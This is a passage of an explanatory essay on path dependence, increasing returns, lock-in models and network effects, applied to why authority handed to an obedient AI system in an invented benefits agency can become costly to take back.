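# Path dependence and increasing returns: why authority given to AI can be hard to take back

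## What makes a grant of authority hard to reverse

Path dependence is the influence of earlier choices on later ones. Economists and political scientists use it to explain why a technology or an institution can outlast the conditions that first favoured it. Railway gauge is a standard example. The engineer George Stephenson used the gauge of the coal tramways near Newcastle for the first modern railways. Over half of the world's routes still have it, although engineers have mostly preferred a broader gauge, according to an encyclopedia entry by Douglas Puffert of the University of Warwick. People may likewise find it hard to take back decisions they hand to an AI system, even one that stops as soon as someone tells it to.

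Suppose a benefits agency receives 40,000 claims a week, more than its officers can handle. The director lets an AI system decide the claims. It reads each application, checks it against tax and tenancy records, grants or refuses it, and sends the letter. Six years later, an audit finds that the system wrongly refuses many people with irregular earnings, and the director wants to stop using it. No law requires the agency to continue, the contract allows termination with notice, and the system would obey an order to stop and do nothing to delay one. Even so, the director could find it hard to stop using the system.

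Even if the director has the legal power to stop using an AI system that decides claims, doing so could be quite expensive. The officers who used to decide claims have moved to other jobs, the housing department has rebuilt its own procedures around getting an answer within a minute, and only the supplier's software can read the case files. None of this is a fault in the system, but all of it makes stopping more expensive. Lost human skill, pressure from rivals, and resistance by the system itself are separate causes of the same difficulty and are not covered here. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models the loss of human skill as a process with two possible resting points.

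Real governments have granted this kind of authority. In Britain, section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows the Secretary of State's benefit decisions to be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section permits the use of computers but doesn't require it, so ministers could return every such decision to officers without amending the law. South Africa has used automated vetting since 2020 to decide who is eligible for its Social Relief of Distress grant. The High Court found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid, and the government appealed, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley recounts in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The South African government is defending its system in court, whereas the invented director has no wish to defend one, so the director's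 example shows only the practical obstacles to reversal.

### Replacement and reclamation

A *grant of authority* is a decision by a person or body to let an AI system make, or in practice settle, a class of decisions. *Revocation* ends the grant, but the decisions still have to be made. A revocation is a *replacement* if another AI system takes them over and a *reclamation* if people take them back. The work involved depends heavily on which of the two it is.

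For the agency, replacement means a new contract, a transfer of records and some months of running two systems side by side. Reclamation means hiring and training a thousand officers, if each can decide forty claims a week, and providing them with desks and managers. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, likewise lists moving to another provider and returning to a lower-technology process as separate options that an institution may or may not keep. Tran notes that leaving a cloud provider can involve rewriting applications for a different interface, moving large datasets, replacing the identity and monitoring services, rebuilding any customised models and retraining staff. Having officers decide the claims by hand would avoid much of that work, but the agency would have to pay a thousand salaries.

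A mechanism that makes authority hard to revoke may tie the agency to one supplier, to AI decision-making in general, or to both. The file format ties the agency to its supplier, because a rival's software cannot read the files. The housing department's one-minute answer ties it to AI in general, because several systems on the market could respond that fast but no officer could. A rule requiring open file formats would make it easier to change suppliers, but it would not change the expectation of a one-minute answer. An agency that can switch among five suppliers within a month can therefore look independent even if it could not manage without AI. The rule might even increase dependence on AI, since an agency that can change suppliers easily has less reason to hesitate before automating more.

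Legal power alone is therefore poor evidence that a grant is reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet still struggle to stop it because there is no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, since independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work and rehearsed transition procedures all make stopping easier. Tran imagines a hospital whose oversight committee can order a system's suspension but which has no safe way to run the service without it. In a second imagined hospital, migration would be easy, but no responsible body has to consider a substantiated complaint. The benefits agency resembles the first hospital. By Tran's standard, a tested export of the data or a funded continuity plan would be better evidence that the agency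 has a real choice than the termination clause in its contract.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". Their explanation of how the two come apart rests on information. A principal (a boss, a board) employs an agent to find and recommend a project. The principal learns enough to judge the projects herself with probability $E$, at a cost $g(E)$ that climbs with the effort she puts in. The agent learns enough with probability $e$. Her own best project is worth $B$ to her. The agent's favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If she keeps the right to decide, her expected payoff is

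$$u_P = E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E).$$

When the principal is informed, she picks her own project and gets $B$. When she is not, she does best to approve whatever an informed agent proposes, because some projects are very bad and she cannot tell which. The agent therefore holds real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability $(1-E)e$, although she could overrule him at any time.

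The benefits agency could go back to requiring an officer's signature on every letter it sends. If officers have time to study only one claim in twenty properly ($E = 0.05$) and the system always has an informed recommendation ($e = 1$), the system would still settle 95 per cent of claims. Aghion and Tirole name several conditions that give the agent more real authority, including too many subordinates per superior, urgent decisions and control divided among several superiors. At least two of these conditions apply to a benefits office with a backlog.

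Not all of the theory carries over to AI. The agent in the model is a person with private interests who works harder when he expects the boss not to interfere, and obedient software need not respond to such incentives. The part about information does carry over. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

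Relying on a supplier also means relying on the values it has trained into its model. A customer can adjust instructions and workflow but cannot undo that training, a situation Park calls "stacked delegation". In experiments with versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after such training, the trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave good reason to. The scenarios were management dilemmas, not benefit claims, so how strongly this would affect the agency is unknown. But if the vendor's training caused the refusals of claimants with irregular earnings, better instructions might not fix the problem, and the director would have to change supplier or bring back officers.

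The line between advising and deciding is blurry in practice too. In *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, the Newsweek journalist Suzanne Blake reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyses food-assistance cases and flags possible problems. Under a recent federal law, most states whose payment error rate reaches 6 per cent will eventually have to pay part of the benefits, and the national rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025. States facing that expense have a reason to want caseworkers to follow the flags. If caseworkers nearly always do, the software effectively decides the flagged cases, even if caseworkers are still formally responsible for the decisions.

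The director can return formal authority from the system to officers with a one-line order. But if each officer then has only a few minutes per claim and starts from the system's summary, the system still has real authority over the decisions.

Aghion and Tirole also consider "contingent delegation", in which a principal can take a decision back, but only at a cost. Reversing a project already under way costs $c$, so the principal steps in only when the best alternative is worth more than $c$. When it is worth less, she lets the agent's choice stand even though she would have preferred something else. Their examples include a president whom only impeachment can remove and a board that loses control only through a takeover. The cost $c$ is fixed in their model. If it grew while the system was in use, the benefits agency would find it harder to take authority back.

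### Two senses of path dependence

Writers use "path dependence" in a broad sense and a narrow one, often without saying which. Pierson (2000) distinguishes the two in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. In the broad sense, which Pierson takes from the historian William Sewell, earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones. In an example Pierson borrows from Andrew Abbott, a group has organised 40 per cent of its potential members, and what that means depends a good deal on whether it used to have 100 per cent or 10.

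The narrow sense of path dependence comes from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who says it has to mean that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high". Pierson adopts this and adds that each step along a path makes a further step in the same direction more likely, because the benefits of staying grow relative to the alternatives. Economists call such a process *increasing returns*. With Pierson's addition, reversal gets harder the longer a country stays on the path, which Levi's wording alone doesn't require.

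The broad sense is too loose for a question about revocation because it does not imply that a path is hard to leave. Suppose the system's wrongful refusals cause a scandal, and for a generation no minister will let software near a benefit claim. The broad sense counts this as path dependence because history mattered, even though it pushed the agency away from AI. An account of why authority is hard to take back cannot use one term for both this and its opposite. Pierson similarly complains that the broad usage has made the idea less clear by grouping sequences that arise in different ways and have different implications. Pierson grants that one could instead keep the broad term and name subtypes within it, and does not expect the dispute over terminology to be finally settled. From here on, path dependence has the narrow sense, in which earlier steps in one direction make that direction harder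 to leave.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios in the debate on AI risk, uses "path dependence" for the way past decisions channel later ones and "lock-in" for the processes that make a choice hard to reverse. Under that usage, lock-in covers much of the narrow sense of path dependence. It is more useful to keep "lock-in" for a state in which small changes in the drawbacks or benefits of the options no longer alter which one people choose. Path dependence may or may not lead to that state. The agency could find revocation increasingly difficult for years without being locked in.

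### Four sources of increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur identified four features of a technology and its social setting that produce increasing returns, which make staying with the technology more attractive the more it is used. Pierson summarises them as set-up costs, learning, coordination and adaptive expectations.

*Set-up costs* are what an organisation pays before it produces anything. Suppose the agency spent £24 million on cleaning its records, connecting them to the tax database and testing the system, and that each claim then costs £2. At about two million claims a year, the average cost is £14 a claim after one year and £4 after six. Now a rival offers a system with the same set-up cost that runs at £1.50 a claim. The rival would have been the better buy at the outset, but switching now would mean spending another £24 million to save £1 million a year, which would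 take 24 years to recover.

That hurdle ties the agency to its supplier, but it is just as high in the first year as in the sixth. Set-up costs make leaving more expensive over time only if they lead to more spending. Arthur had this effect in mind when he argued that a large fixed investment makes further investment in the same technology pay well. Once the agency has connected the tax records for housing claims, it can add disability claims cheaply, so it does, and whoever replaces the system must then rebuild both. Some of the original spending, especially on clean digital records, would also be useful to any other AI supplier. That spending makes it easier to switch suppliers, but no cheaper to take the authority back from AI.

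*Learning* makes a system more useful to people who have worked with it. In the system's second year, the agency's staff notice that it misreads seasonal wages, and they write a routine that catches most of the errors. The supplier's engineers correct others. A new system would lack both improvements. Knowing one product's quirks ties the agency to its supplier, whereas skill in auditing automated decisions would transfer to a rival product but be of little use to an officer deciding claims by hand. The gains probably shrink over time, since staff tend to find the common faults first.

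*Coordination* effects occur when an option becomes worth more to each user as others adopt it or build things that fit it. The housing department's one-minute procedure is an example. Once it exists, a charity that helps tenants redesigns its advice service around the quick answer, and a neighbouring agency buys the same system so that families who move across the boundary need not apply twice. Both would now bear part of the burden of a revocation, and the director controls neither. The charity could work with any system that is fast enough, but the neighbouring agency depends more on this supplier because it needs compatible files.

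With *adaptive expectations*, people act on a forecast of what others will choose and so help to make it true. If law graduates expect the agency never to employ claims officers again, they train for something else, and a director who wants a thousand officers finds few applicants, which ties the agency to AI in general. If software firms expect one supplier to dominate, they write add-ons only for its system, which ties the agency to that supplier. Expectations may be the easiest of the four to reverse, since a credible date for the return of human officers would give graduates a reason to prepare. But it is hard to make a date credible while everything else suggests that the officers will not return.

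Arthur was writing about technologies, but the economic historian Douglass North argued that all four features also apply to institutions. Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to such processes. He adds that Arthur's case was about how a technology interacts with the social activity around it, not about the technology itself. The agency illustrates this, because the same software would be easy to remove if it had been installed last week in an office that nobody else relied on.

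### Does the cost rise, and by which route?

The test for any mechanism that might protect a grant of authority is whether it makes the grant harder to revoke with time and use, and how. Many obstacles fail this test. A termination fee that shrinks as the contract runs down makes leaving cheaper every year. Old equipment can stay in service because its owner has already paid for it, but Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, and it lasts only as long as the equipment does. A large obstacle that never changes also fails, and the director could have foreseen it on the day of signing.

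A rising cost, by contrast, changes which faults are worth acting on. Suppose the auditors value ending the wrongful refusals at £10 million over the agency's planning period. The director would stop the system after one year, if revocation costs £6 million, but keep it after six, if revocation costs £15 million, even though the defect and the director's legal powers are the same. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, $c$ now exceeds the value of the alternative.

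How long a system has been in place can also be a poor guide to how hard it is to remove. A system that handles a few hundred unusual claims a year may be as easy to remove after a decade as after a month, while one that three departments build on within its first year may already be hard to leave. Replacement and reclamation need separate estimates, because one can get easier while the other gets harder. Each year of cleaner digital records makes it easier for the next supplier to take over, but it doesn't help anyone find the thousand officers needed to take the work back.

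## How early choices lock in, and how often they do

The director can estimate what the agency itself would have to spend to leave its AI system, but part of the cost depends on other agencies. If most of them also use AI, trainers, auditors and software firms will mostly cater for AI, and an office that goes back to human officers will find little support. So it matters how agencies as a group come to favour one way of deciding claims, and whether they could as easily have favoured the other.

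### The Pólya urn

A Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The same process can describe how agencies imitate one another. If red stands for AI and blue for human officers, each draw represents a new agency copying an earlier one picked at random.

Early draws matter far more than late ones. The first draw moves the share of red from a half to either two thirds or one third, but once the urn holds a hundred balls, a draw moves the share by less than one percentage point. The share therefore settles, though nobody can predict where. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so a second urn with the same start and the same rule may end up mostly blue.

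In the simple urn, both colours keep a share of the balls. For one colour to take over, being ahead has to help more than it does there. The economic historian David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, imagines typists deciding in random order which keyboard to learn. Each choice makes the same keyboard cheaper for later typists to choose. If these costs keep falling without limit, one keyboard's share eventually approaches 100 per cent, and the early choices largely determine which keyboard it is.

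### Arthur's model

Typists and agencies influence each other's choices, but they also have their own preferences, which take some pressure to overcome. Arthur (1983) modelled this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and a later version reached a wide audience when a journal published it in 1989. Arthur had technologies such as steam and petrol engines in mind. Here the two options are an AI system, A, and a human-run process, B.

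Agencies come in two types, in equal numbers. R-type agencies prefer AI at the outset, perhaps because they have long backlogs of simple claims. S-type agencies prefer human officers, perhaps because their cases are complicated. Each agency's payoff also rises with the number of agencies that have already made the same choice, through any of Arthur's four sources of increasing returns. If $n_A$ agencies have chosen AI and $n_B$ have chosen people, the payoffs are:

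| | AI system (A) | Human-run process (B) |
|---|---|---|
| R-type agency | $a_R + r n_A$ | $b_R + r n_B$ |
| S-type agency | $a_S + s n_A$ | $b_S + s n_B$ |

One more earlier adopter is worth $r$ to R-types and $s$ to S-types. R-types initially prefer AI by $a_R - b_R$, and S-types initially prefer people by $b_S - a_S$. Agencies choose one at a time. An outside observer knows everything about them except the order in which they will choose, and considers the next agency equally likely to be either type.

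Let $d = n_A - n_B$ be AI's lead, which is negative when people are ahead. An R-type chooses AI as long as $a_R + r n_A$ exceeds $b_R + r n_B$. Rearranging, it gives up on AI once the human-run process leads by

$$L = \frac{a_R - b_R}{r}.$$

By the same steps, an S-type gives up on people once AI leads by

$$U = \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

Between these two barriers each type follows its own preference, so AI's lead goes up by one when an R-type arrives and down by one when an S-type does. The lead moves like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. But when it reaches $U$, both types choose AI, and every later agency adds to the lead. When it reaches $-L$, both types choose people, and the human-run process takes over in the same way. (At the barrier itself an agency is indifferent. The arithmetic below assumes that it then follows the leader, and that $L$ and $U$ are whole numbers.)

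The chance that AI wins follows from this. Write $h(d)$ for that chance when AI's lead is $d$. Since the next agency moves the lead up or down with equal probability,

$$h(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}h(d+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}h(d-1).$$

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, which means that $h$ is a straight line. It has to equal 0 at $-L$, where AI has lost, and 1 at $U$, where AI has won. The only such line is $h(d) = (d+L)/(L+U)$, so from an even start AI wins with probability

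$$h(0) = \frac{L}{L+U}.$$

AI's chances improve with $L$ because $L$ measures how far AI can fall behind before the agencies that like it abandon it. The average number of adoptions before one side wins, $T(d)$, comes from a similar equation with one adoption added at each step:

$$T(d) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}T(d+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}T(d-1).$$

Since $T$ is zero at both barriers, the solution is $T(d) = (d+L)(U-d)$, and from an even start the average is $L \cdot U$.

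Suppose both types have a natural preference of 4 and each earlier adopter is worth 0.5. Then $L = U = 8$, each side is equally likely to win, and it takes 64 adoptions on average for one to do so. If each earlier adopter is worth 1 instead, both barriers fall to 4 and the average falls to 16. Doubling the weight agencies give to each other's choices therefore settles the contest in a quarter as many adoptions, which leaves much less time to learn which option is better.

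The model also shows why the timing of a policy matters. Suppose a ministry pays for four AI pilots before anyone else has chosen. With barriers of 8, AI's chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to $12/16$, or 75 per cent. Four extra pilots after either side has won by a wide margin would change nothing. Arthur therefore recommends that a government with a clear favourite should push the process towards it at the beginning.

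Intervening late takes a larger subsidy than intervening early. Suppose AI is 100 adopters ahead and $s$ is still 0.5. The lead is worth 50 to an S-type agency, and its preference for people offsets only 4 of that. The agency will choose people only if the subsidy is above $0.5 \times 100 - 4 = 46$, more than eleven times the strength of its preference. An R-type would need more than 54. A subsidy of 10 would have worked on S-types while AI's lead was below 28, but now it changes no agency's choice, so AI stays locked in.

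Lock-in can also happen without chance. Arthur thinks the most common case in practice is a technology that people adopt for good reasons and then cannot easily leave when conditions change. In the model, this is a run of R-types followed by an endless line of S-types. A change in the law that made most claims complicated could cause this shift. If the first eight agencies all have simple claims and choose AI, every later S-type will choose AI too, although none would have done so without the earlier adoptions.

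### Agencies that can reconsider

In Arthur's model, each agency chooses once, with its payoff fixed at that point, and never reconsiders. The model therefore explains why new agencies keep choosing AI, but not why an agency that already uses it would struggle to stop.

Adding a *switching cost* covers the second question. Let an agency receive its payoff every year, depending on how many others use each option at the time, and let it pay $K$ to change. An S-type agency that uses AI would gain $s(U-d)$ a year from going back to people, ignoring the small effect of its own move on the lead. If it discounts future years at a rate $\rho$ and expects the gain to last, the gain is worth $s(U-d)/\rho$ today. The agency leaves AI only if this exceeds $K$, in other words if

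$$d < U - \frac{\rho K}{s}.$$

With $U = 8$, $s = 0.5$, a discount rate of 5 per cent and a switching cost of 40, the right-hand side is 4. A new S-type agency would choose the human-run process whenever AI's lead was below 8, but an agency already using AI would return to that process only if the lead was below 4. If the switching cost grows to 120, the threshold falls to $-4$, and the agency stays with AI until the human-run process is more than four adopters ahead. An agency can therefore keep a system that it would not choose today, even though its preferences have not changed.

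*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an online reading guide, explains that sticking with an old technology is a Nash equilibrium unless the discounted gain from a new one exceeds the switching cost, $K$. In that equilibrium, nobody does better by switching alone. $K$ depends on where the decisions would go. An agency might face a $K$ of 40 for moving to another AI supplier and 120 for rehiring its officers, so it could be able to replace its system but not to reclaim the decisions.

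A second assumption, which matters at least as much, is that each further adopter always adds the same amount to the payoff. Arthur notes that if the gains run out, both options can survive. If the advantage of following other agencies could never be worth more than 3, an S-type with a preference of 4 would choose people however far AI was ahead, and no barrier would exist. Arthur's example of a shared market is cotton spinning, where the ring and the mule, two spinning machines, coexisted into the 1920s. The ring worked well only with a narrow range of cotton, whereas the mule was less efficient but could handle a wider range. Benefit claims might split the same way, with AI deciding routine claims and officers deciding unusual ones, depending on how large the gains from conformity can get.

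### Increasing returns without accidents

The political scientist Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, a draft of an article published in 2006, argues that neither increasing returns nor path dependence implies the other. Page uses a broader sense of path dependence than the one adopted above. In the strongest form Page describes, the long-run outcome itself depends on what happened earlier.

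Arthur's own model includes a case where returns increase but the outcome doesn't depend on early events. If every agency is an R-type, the first chooses AI, which makes AI still better for the second. Every agency chooses AI, whatever order they arrive in. AI's lead still grows with each adoption, and so does the subsidy needed to persuade the next agency to choose people. In the narrow sense, this process is fully path dependent. Showing that authority will be hard to take back therefore doesn't require showing that history could have gone differently.

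Dependence on history can also arise without increasing returns. Page points out that when money, space or time is short, choosing one thing excludes others. An agency that spends its only training budget on running an AI system cannot spend it on new officers. The next year it has staff who can run the system but no new officers, even if the system did not improve with use. Page thinks this kind of exclusion is the real cause in many cases that people attribute to increasing returns. The two causes call for different remedies, since a second training budget would help with the exclusion but do little if the agency kept the system because many others used it.

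Page also points out, contrary to a common reading, that the next draw from a Pólya urn depends on how many balls of each colour it holds, not on the order in which they arrived. Drawing two reds and then a blue has a probability of 1/12, the same as drawing a blue and then two reds. Page calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path". For an agency, however, the order of events often matters. An agency that dismisses its officers before testing the AI system is worse placed than one that tests the system before dismissing them.

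### When quality falls as adoption spreads

Arthur assumes that more use makes a technology better, or at least no worse. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, drops that assumption for AI and studies whether people check an AI system's output or simply accept it. Checking takes effort, so those who check fall behind if everyone else accepts the output and gets more done. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person has a reason to stop checking even though all of them would be better off if everyone checked.

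As unchecked use spreads, errors spread with it, and people become worse at spotting them. Hila writes the payoff from joining $n_A$ other users as

$$U_A(n_A) = \frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r n_A,$$

where $P_A$ is the quality of the results, $C_A$ is the effort of getting them, and $r n_A$ is Arthur's gain from doing what others do. Hila's displayed formula makes quality fall from the first user onwards, while the accompanying text lets it rise at first and fall only after a threshold. The second version seems more plausible, since early users find many of the faults.

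In an invented example, effort is 1 for both options and $r$ is 0.5. AI's quality is 40 for up to 40 users, then drops by 0.6 with each additional user. Human officers' quality is always 30. With 40 users, each agency using AI gets $40 + 20 = 60$. With 100 users, AI's quality is only 4, but each agency still gets $4 + 50 = 54$. An agency that switched back to officers by itself would get only 30, so none does, even though the officers' decisions would be more than seven times as good. If all 100 switched back together, each would get 80.

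This result depends heavily on the gain from conformity having no ceiling. If that gain is capped at 20, an agency with AI gets only 24 when there are 100 users, so it would leave by itself. The paper shows that lock-in can survive falling quality, but Hila offers no data, so whether AI systems behave this way remains open. Hila expects some users to keep checking, particularly where colleagues talk openly about their use of AI or an institution requires audits and disclosure. Such rules directly lower the payoff from unchecked acceptance.

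### The keyboard and the case against it

Models like these show what could happen. For evidence that it does, economists have argued about one example more than any other, the keyboard.

David's account begins in the 1860s with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and by 1873, when the Remington company took over manufacture, the layout was close to today's QWERTY. QWERTY had no great lead at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs that did not jam were appearing, and some had a keyboard whose middle row alone could spell over 70 per cent of English words.

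Touch typing came next, and its inventors developed it for Remington's layout. David identifies three features that together produced lock-in. Machines and typists had to match (*technical interrelatedness*). A layout became cheaper to use as more people adopted it (*economies of scale*). A typist who had learned one layout could not easily unlearn it (*quasi-irreversibility of investment*). Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply but typists could not, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY. David adds that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, a later layout, the Dvorak keyboard, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

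The case for QWERTY as a bad choice that stuck depends mostly on that last claim. If it is true, the world has kept a worse keyboard even though switching would have been cheap. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis dismissed the claim in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), as they had in an article five years earlier. Galbraith and Kay (2025) go further in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, arguing that the layout was a deliberate and efficient design. If they are right, QWERTY is a poor example of a bad choice that stuck, though it could still be an example of a choice that became expensive to reverse.

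Liebowitz and Margolis separate these possibilities into three degrees of path dependence:

- *First-degree*: an early choice is costly to leave, but there is nothing wrong with it. An agency picks one of two equally good systems and stays with it.
- *Second-degree*: the choice turns out badly, in a way that nobody could have known at the time. An agency adopts the best system available and discovers years later that it fails people with irregular earnings.
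- *Third-degree*: a better option is or was feasible, somebody knows or could have known this, and people still fail to take it. They call such an error remediable.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two kinds of path dependence are everywhere, but argue that only the third would show that markets fail. They think the third kind is rare because a known improvement is an opportunity for profit. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, although B has the higher payoff once more than thirty people use it. Arthur's adopters all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if adopters knew these payoffs and gained from later arrivals, they would foresee that others would join them and choose B at once. If adopters gained only from earlier arrivals, everyone would want to wait, so someone would have to pay the first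 ones to go ahead. They compare choosing a technology to choosing a town. A landowner in the better town can offer cheap leases to the first firms and recover the money from later ones, and a patent owner can do the same with adopters of a technology.

Their main historical case is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS arrived in 1977. Buyers preferred VHS, whose larger tapes recorded for longer, and within months it was outselling Betamax despite Betamax's head start and network of users. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

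The case is good evidence that a lead can be fragile, but it comes from a young market in which most customers had not yet bought a recorder and so had no machine or tapes to replace. It is weaker evidence about a market full of committed users, whose position is closer to that of an agency six years into a contract.

Liebowitz and Margolis also use "remediable" narrowly, because they count the cost of arranging a change as part of the cost of the change. If getting everyone to move would cost more than it gained, staying put is not an error in their sense. At the benefits agency after six years, for example, revocation costs £15 million and ending the wrongful refusals is worth £10 million. They would call this second-degree path dependence at most, assuming that nobody could have foreseen the fault. It would become third-degree if the director kept the system after one year, when stopping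 it cost £6 million. So even if they are right that remediable error is rare, there could still be a great deal of authority that would cost more to take back than doing so would gain.

### Platforms in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid the disputes over which option was better that arise in historical cases, because the experimenter decides. In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose between two platforms, one of which was better for everyone if everyone used it. According to a summary by HKUST (2010), Hossain's university in Hong Kong, eighty participants played in groups of four over fifteen periods. For the first third of each run, only one platform was open, usually the worse one, and after that participants could choose between the two.

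All sixty runs of the 2009 experiment ended with the whole group on one platform, never the worse one. When the better platform arrived late and charged more for entry, it took about four periods to reach 90 per cent of the market. A follow-up, *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011), again found that groups moved to the more efficient platform when the two differed mainly in quality. The economist Tyler Cowen took the 2009 result as a reason to give up the theory of lock-in, with a possible exception for languages, where switching is truly difficult (*Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, Marginal Revolution).

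To check how robust the finding was, Heggedal and Helland (2014, first released in 2012) repeated the experiment with students at a Norwegian business school in *Platform Selection in the Lab* and got the same result. The game resembles a market with two buyers and two sellers, who earn the most when they face many trading partners and few competitors. They then changed one number in each payoff table. In one version, everyone earned 9 if all four chose the better platform and 7 if all four chose the worse one. They raised the payoff for being the only seller on the worse platform, with both buyers there, from 8 to 19.

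The change sharply reduced the better platform's share, although in standard theory it should not matter. The other seller, left alone on the better platform, would earn only 1 and ought to move, so the situation cannot last. Economists call a payoff in such a situation "out of equilibrium". In the last of the three rounds, the better platform's average share was about 97 per cent across the twelve markets with the original payoffs and about 36 per cent across the fifteen with the raised ones. In the treatments where the worse platform had the early monopoly, people also chose the better one somewhat less often later. Heggedal and Helland estimate the effect at 9 percentage points with the original payoffs, where it is less certain, and 11 with the raised ones.

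Heggedal and Helland attribute this to people repeating whatever had recently paid them well. Somebody who once earned 19 on the worse platform kept going back for it. But the groups did not get stuck there either. With the raised payoffs, 27 per cent of decisions in the last round differed from the person's previous one, compared with 4 per cent with the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland found that groups can fail to agree on the better option. They say this is not a QWERTY outcome, in which a group agrees on the worse option and cannot leave.

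Neither experiment tests Arthur's model very closely. Bozzo (2009), a critique of Hossain and Morgan, points out that payoffs in their game do not build up with past adoptions and that players do not arrive in random order, since the same four play every period. The more serious gap for revocation is that players could change platforms every period without paying to leave, and had no staff to retrain or files to convert. The sixty runs are decent evidence that a head start alone will not protect a worse option when people can see the better one and move freely. They provide little evidence about an agency with a large switching cost.

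### What carries over to public authority

Pierson's reply to Liebowitz and Margolis is mostly about politics, not the keyboard. Their argument depends on competition, on people learning from results, and on someone being able to profit from an improvement. Pierson argues that all three are weak in politics, even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about markets. A firm that keeps a bad system may lose customers to a rival, but people who need housing support cannot take their claim to another government. Voters and officials often cannot tell whether a policy has worked, or why it failed. Politicians also tend to focus on the next election, so they have little reason to accept the drawbacks of a change whose benefits will come after they have left. Liebowitz and Margolis concede part of this in a footnote, citing the economist Oliver Williamson's point that parties may deliberately make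 a political bargain hard to alter.

Pierson also disputes the focus on remediable error. It is reasonable to ask whether anyone could have done better before recommending a policy, but explaining why a society has the institutions it has requires understanding the irremediable cases too. The same goes for authority given to AI. If a government finds in ten years that taking decisions back is too difficult in practice, it will still have that problem even if the original choice was reasonable given what people knew.

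The benefits agency shows how the market's main way of correcting errors can fail. Liebowitz and Margolis expect those who would gain from an improvement to pay for it. Suppose the wrongful refusals cost claimants £30 million over the planning period, and the auditors' £10 million covers only the part that falls on public budgets. Stopping the system for £15 million would then be worthwhile for society. But the people who would gain are those the agency has refused benefits, and they could not offer it £15 million. This would be a third-degree error, and no entrepreneur could make money by fixing it.

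However, politics has its own ways of correcting mistakes, and Pierson's argument may understate them. David blamed decentralised decisions for keeping QWERTY in place, but a ministry can order all its agencies to change on the same day, which no typewriter buyer could do. Courts can hear claimants who have no money to offer, as the South African grant case shows, and an auditor can publish errors that the agency would prefer to ignore. These correctives don't depend on anyone making a profit, but they are much less automatic than losing customers, because someone has to notice the fault and have the power and the will to act.

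Nobody has a reliable figure for how often early choices lock in. Heggedal and Helland observe that long study of historical cases has not produced agreement even about markets, and nobody has made a comparable count for public grants of authority to AI. The evidence suggests that people escape a worse option fairly readily when they can see the better one, switch with little expense or effort, and benefit from the switch themselves. Public agencies will often lack at least one of these conditions, so lock-in is probably more common among them than in the markets that Liebowitz and Margolis studied, though how much more common is a guess.

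Market correctives, where they work, will work better for replacing one AI system with another than for returning decisions to people. A rival AI supplier can convert the agency's files for free, run its system alongside the old one for six months, and recover the expense from later fees. But nobody owns the practice of having officers decide claims, so no investor can earn back the cost of hiring and training a thousand officers.

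## Network effects: when organisations gain from using the same system

In Arthur's model, each earlier adopter adds a fixed amount to a system's value for later adopters, but the model doesn't specify the source of that added value. When organisations deal with one another, much of it can come from coordination. Each user gains when others use the same or a compatible system, which economists call a *network effect*. An agency that stops using such a system loses this gain, even if its own officers would decide claims better than the system does.

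### Direct and indirect effects

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several ways in which people benefit when others use the same product. The benefit is direct when users connect with each other. A telephone, for instance, is worth more when more people have one. The benefit can also be indirect, through the supply of something else. Popular computers attract more software, so buyers care how many other people buy similar ones. Repairs can matter too. Foreign cars at first sold poorly because buyers knew that fewer garages could service them.

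For the benefits agency, being able to share files with its neighbour is a direct network effect. An indirect effect is that more firms will train staff in the system, audit it and write add-ons for it if fifty agencies use it.

Compatibility determines who belongs to the network. If only one supplier's software can read the files, the network consists of that supplier's customers, but if every AI system can read them, it includes everyone who uses AI. Officers working by hand could also belong if they can read and write the same files.

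Buyers often have to choose before they know how large each network will become. Katz and Shapiro write a buyer's willingness to pay as

$$r + v(y^e),$$

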